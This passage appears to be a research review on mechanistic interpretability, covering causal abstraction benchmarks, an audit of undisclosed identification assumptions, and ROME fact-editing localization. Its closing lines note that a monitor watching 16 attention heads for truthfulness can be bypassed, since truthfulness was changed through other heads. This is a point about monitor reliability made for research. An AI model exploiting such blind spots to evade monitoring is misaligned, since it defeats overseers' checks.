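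One team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised its accuracy at locating the variable for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before this is treated as progress, because a flexible map may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. The benchmark makes scores comparable, but a method that scores higher doesn't always explain the model better.

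### An audit of published claims

Researchers can use good methods without stating the assumptions behind their conclusions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined 10 papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes. None had a section on identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which the evidence would support the causal claim. Six discussed some of these assumptions and four stated none. In five, the researchers treated a score such as circuit faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining what else the claim required.

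In an extension to 30 papers, Lin and Liu again report that none had such a section. They count between 19 and 26 papers that use a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolve disagreements between coders.

Lin and Liu chose the first 10 papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the results cannot show how common the problem is. Two people coded the 30 papers, but only from titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract cannot show whether the main text has a particular section, so the count of 0 out of 30 adds almost no evidence. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

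Some of the individual judgements are debatable too. Lin and Liu record no test in the IOI paper that could have counted against its claims. But in that paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit does the task as well as the model, includes everything the model uses and leaves out everything irrelevant. They reported that the circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend on the counts. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what would change if it were false. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. A researcher needs this assumption to say that the patch reveals how the model normally works, but not to report that patching head 9.9 changed the logit difference by a certain amount.

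### What the disagreement is about

Geiger, Icard, Potts and their co-authors think causal theory made claims about networks testable. For example, an ablation study could have found heads that matter for addition, and researchers could then have described those heads as carrying the one. An interchange intervention required a prediction for every pair of sums, and the predictions failed. The shared definitions also let Mueller and colleagues compare neurons, learned subspaces and autoencoder features on the same scale, and many researchers did not expect the result.

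Those who think the causal vocabulary is more advanced than the practice can accept all this. They object to inferring from a score that, for example, "these heads encode truthfulness". The experiment on Alpaca supports them, because the original evidence looked convincing until someone trained equally good edits elsewhere. Using causal terms did not prevent the mistake, and researchers exposed it by comparing the results with random heads, which requires no causal theory. Stating assumptions more clearly would help only if researchers also tested them.

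Williams and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the field needs philosophers as continuing partners in clarifying its concepts and refining its methods. The dispute over editing is a good argument for their view. Researchers had accurate measurements of tracing and editing, but they had not settled whether "where the model stores a fact" meant where its activations carry the fact or where a change in weights would alter it, and more measurements would not have settled that. Still, philosophy could only separate the two questions. Researchers needed an experiment, on 652 facts, to show that the answers differ.

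People who judge methods by their usefulness may see little need to resolve this. Editing layer 6 with ROME changes GPT-J's answers whether or not the model stores the fact there, and a developer can choose the layer by trying several. This approach is reasonable if the developer tests everything the edit is supposed to achieve, including the reversed facts and synonyms on which ROME did badly. Other uses require stronger localization. Someone monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads needs to know that truthfulness cannot change while those heads stay the same, but Wang and Veitch changed it through other heads.
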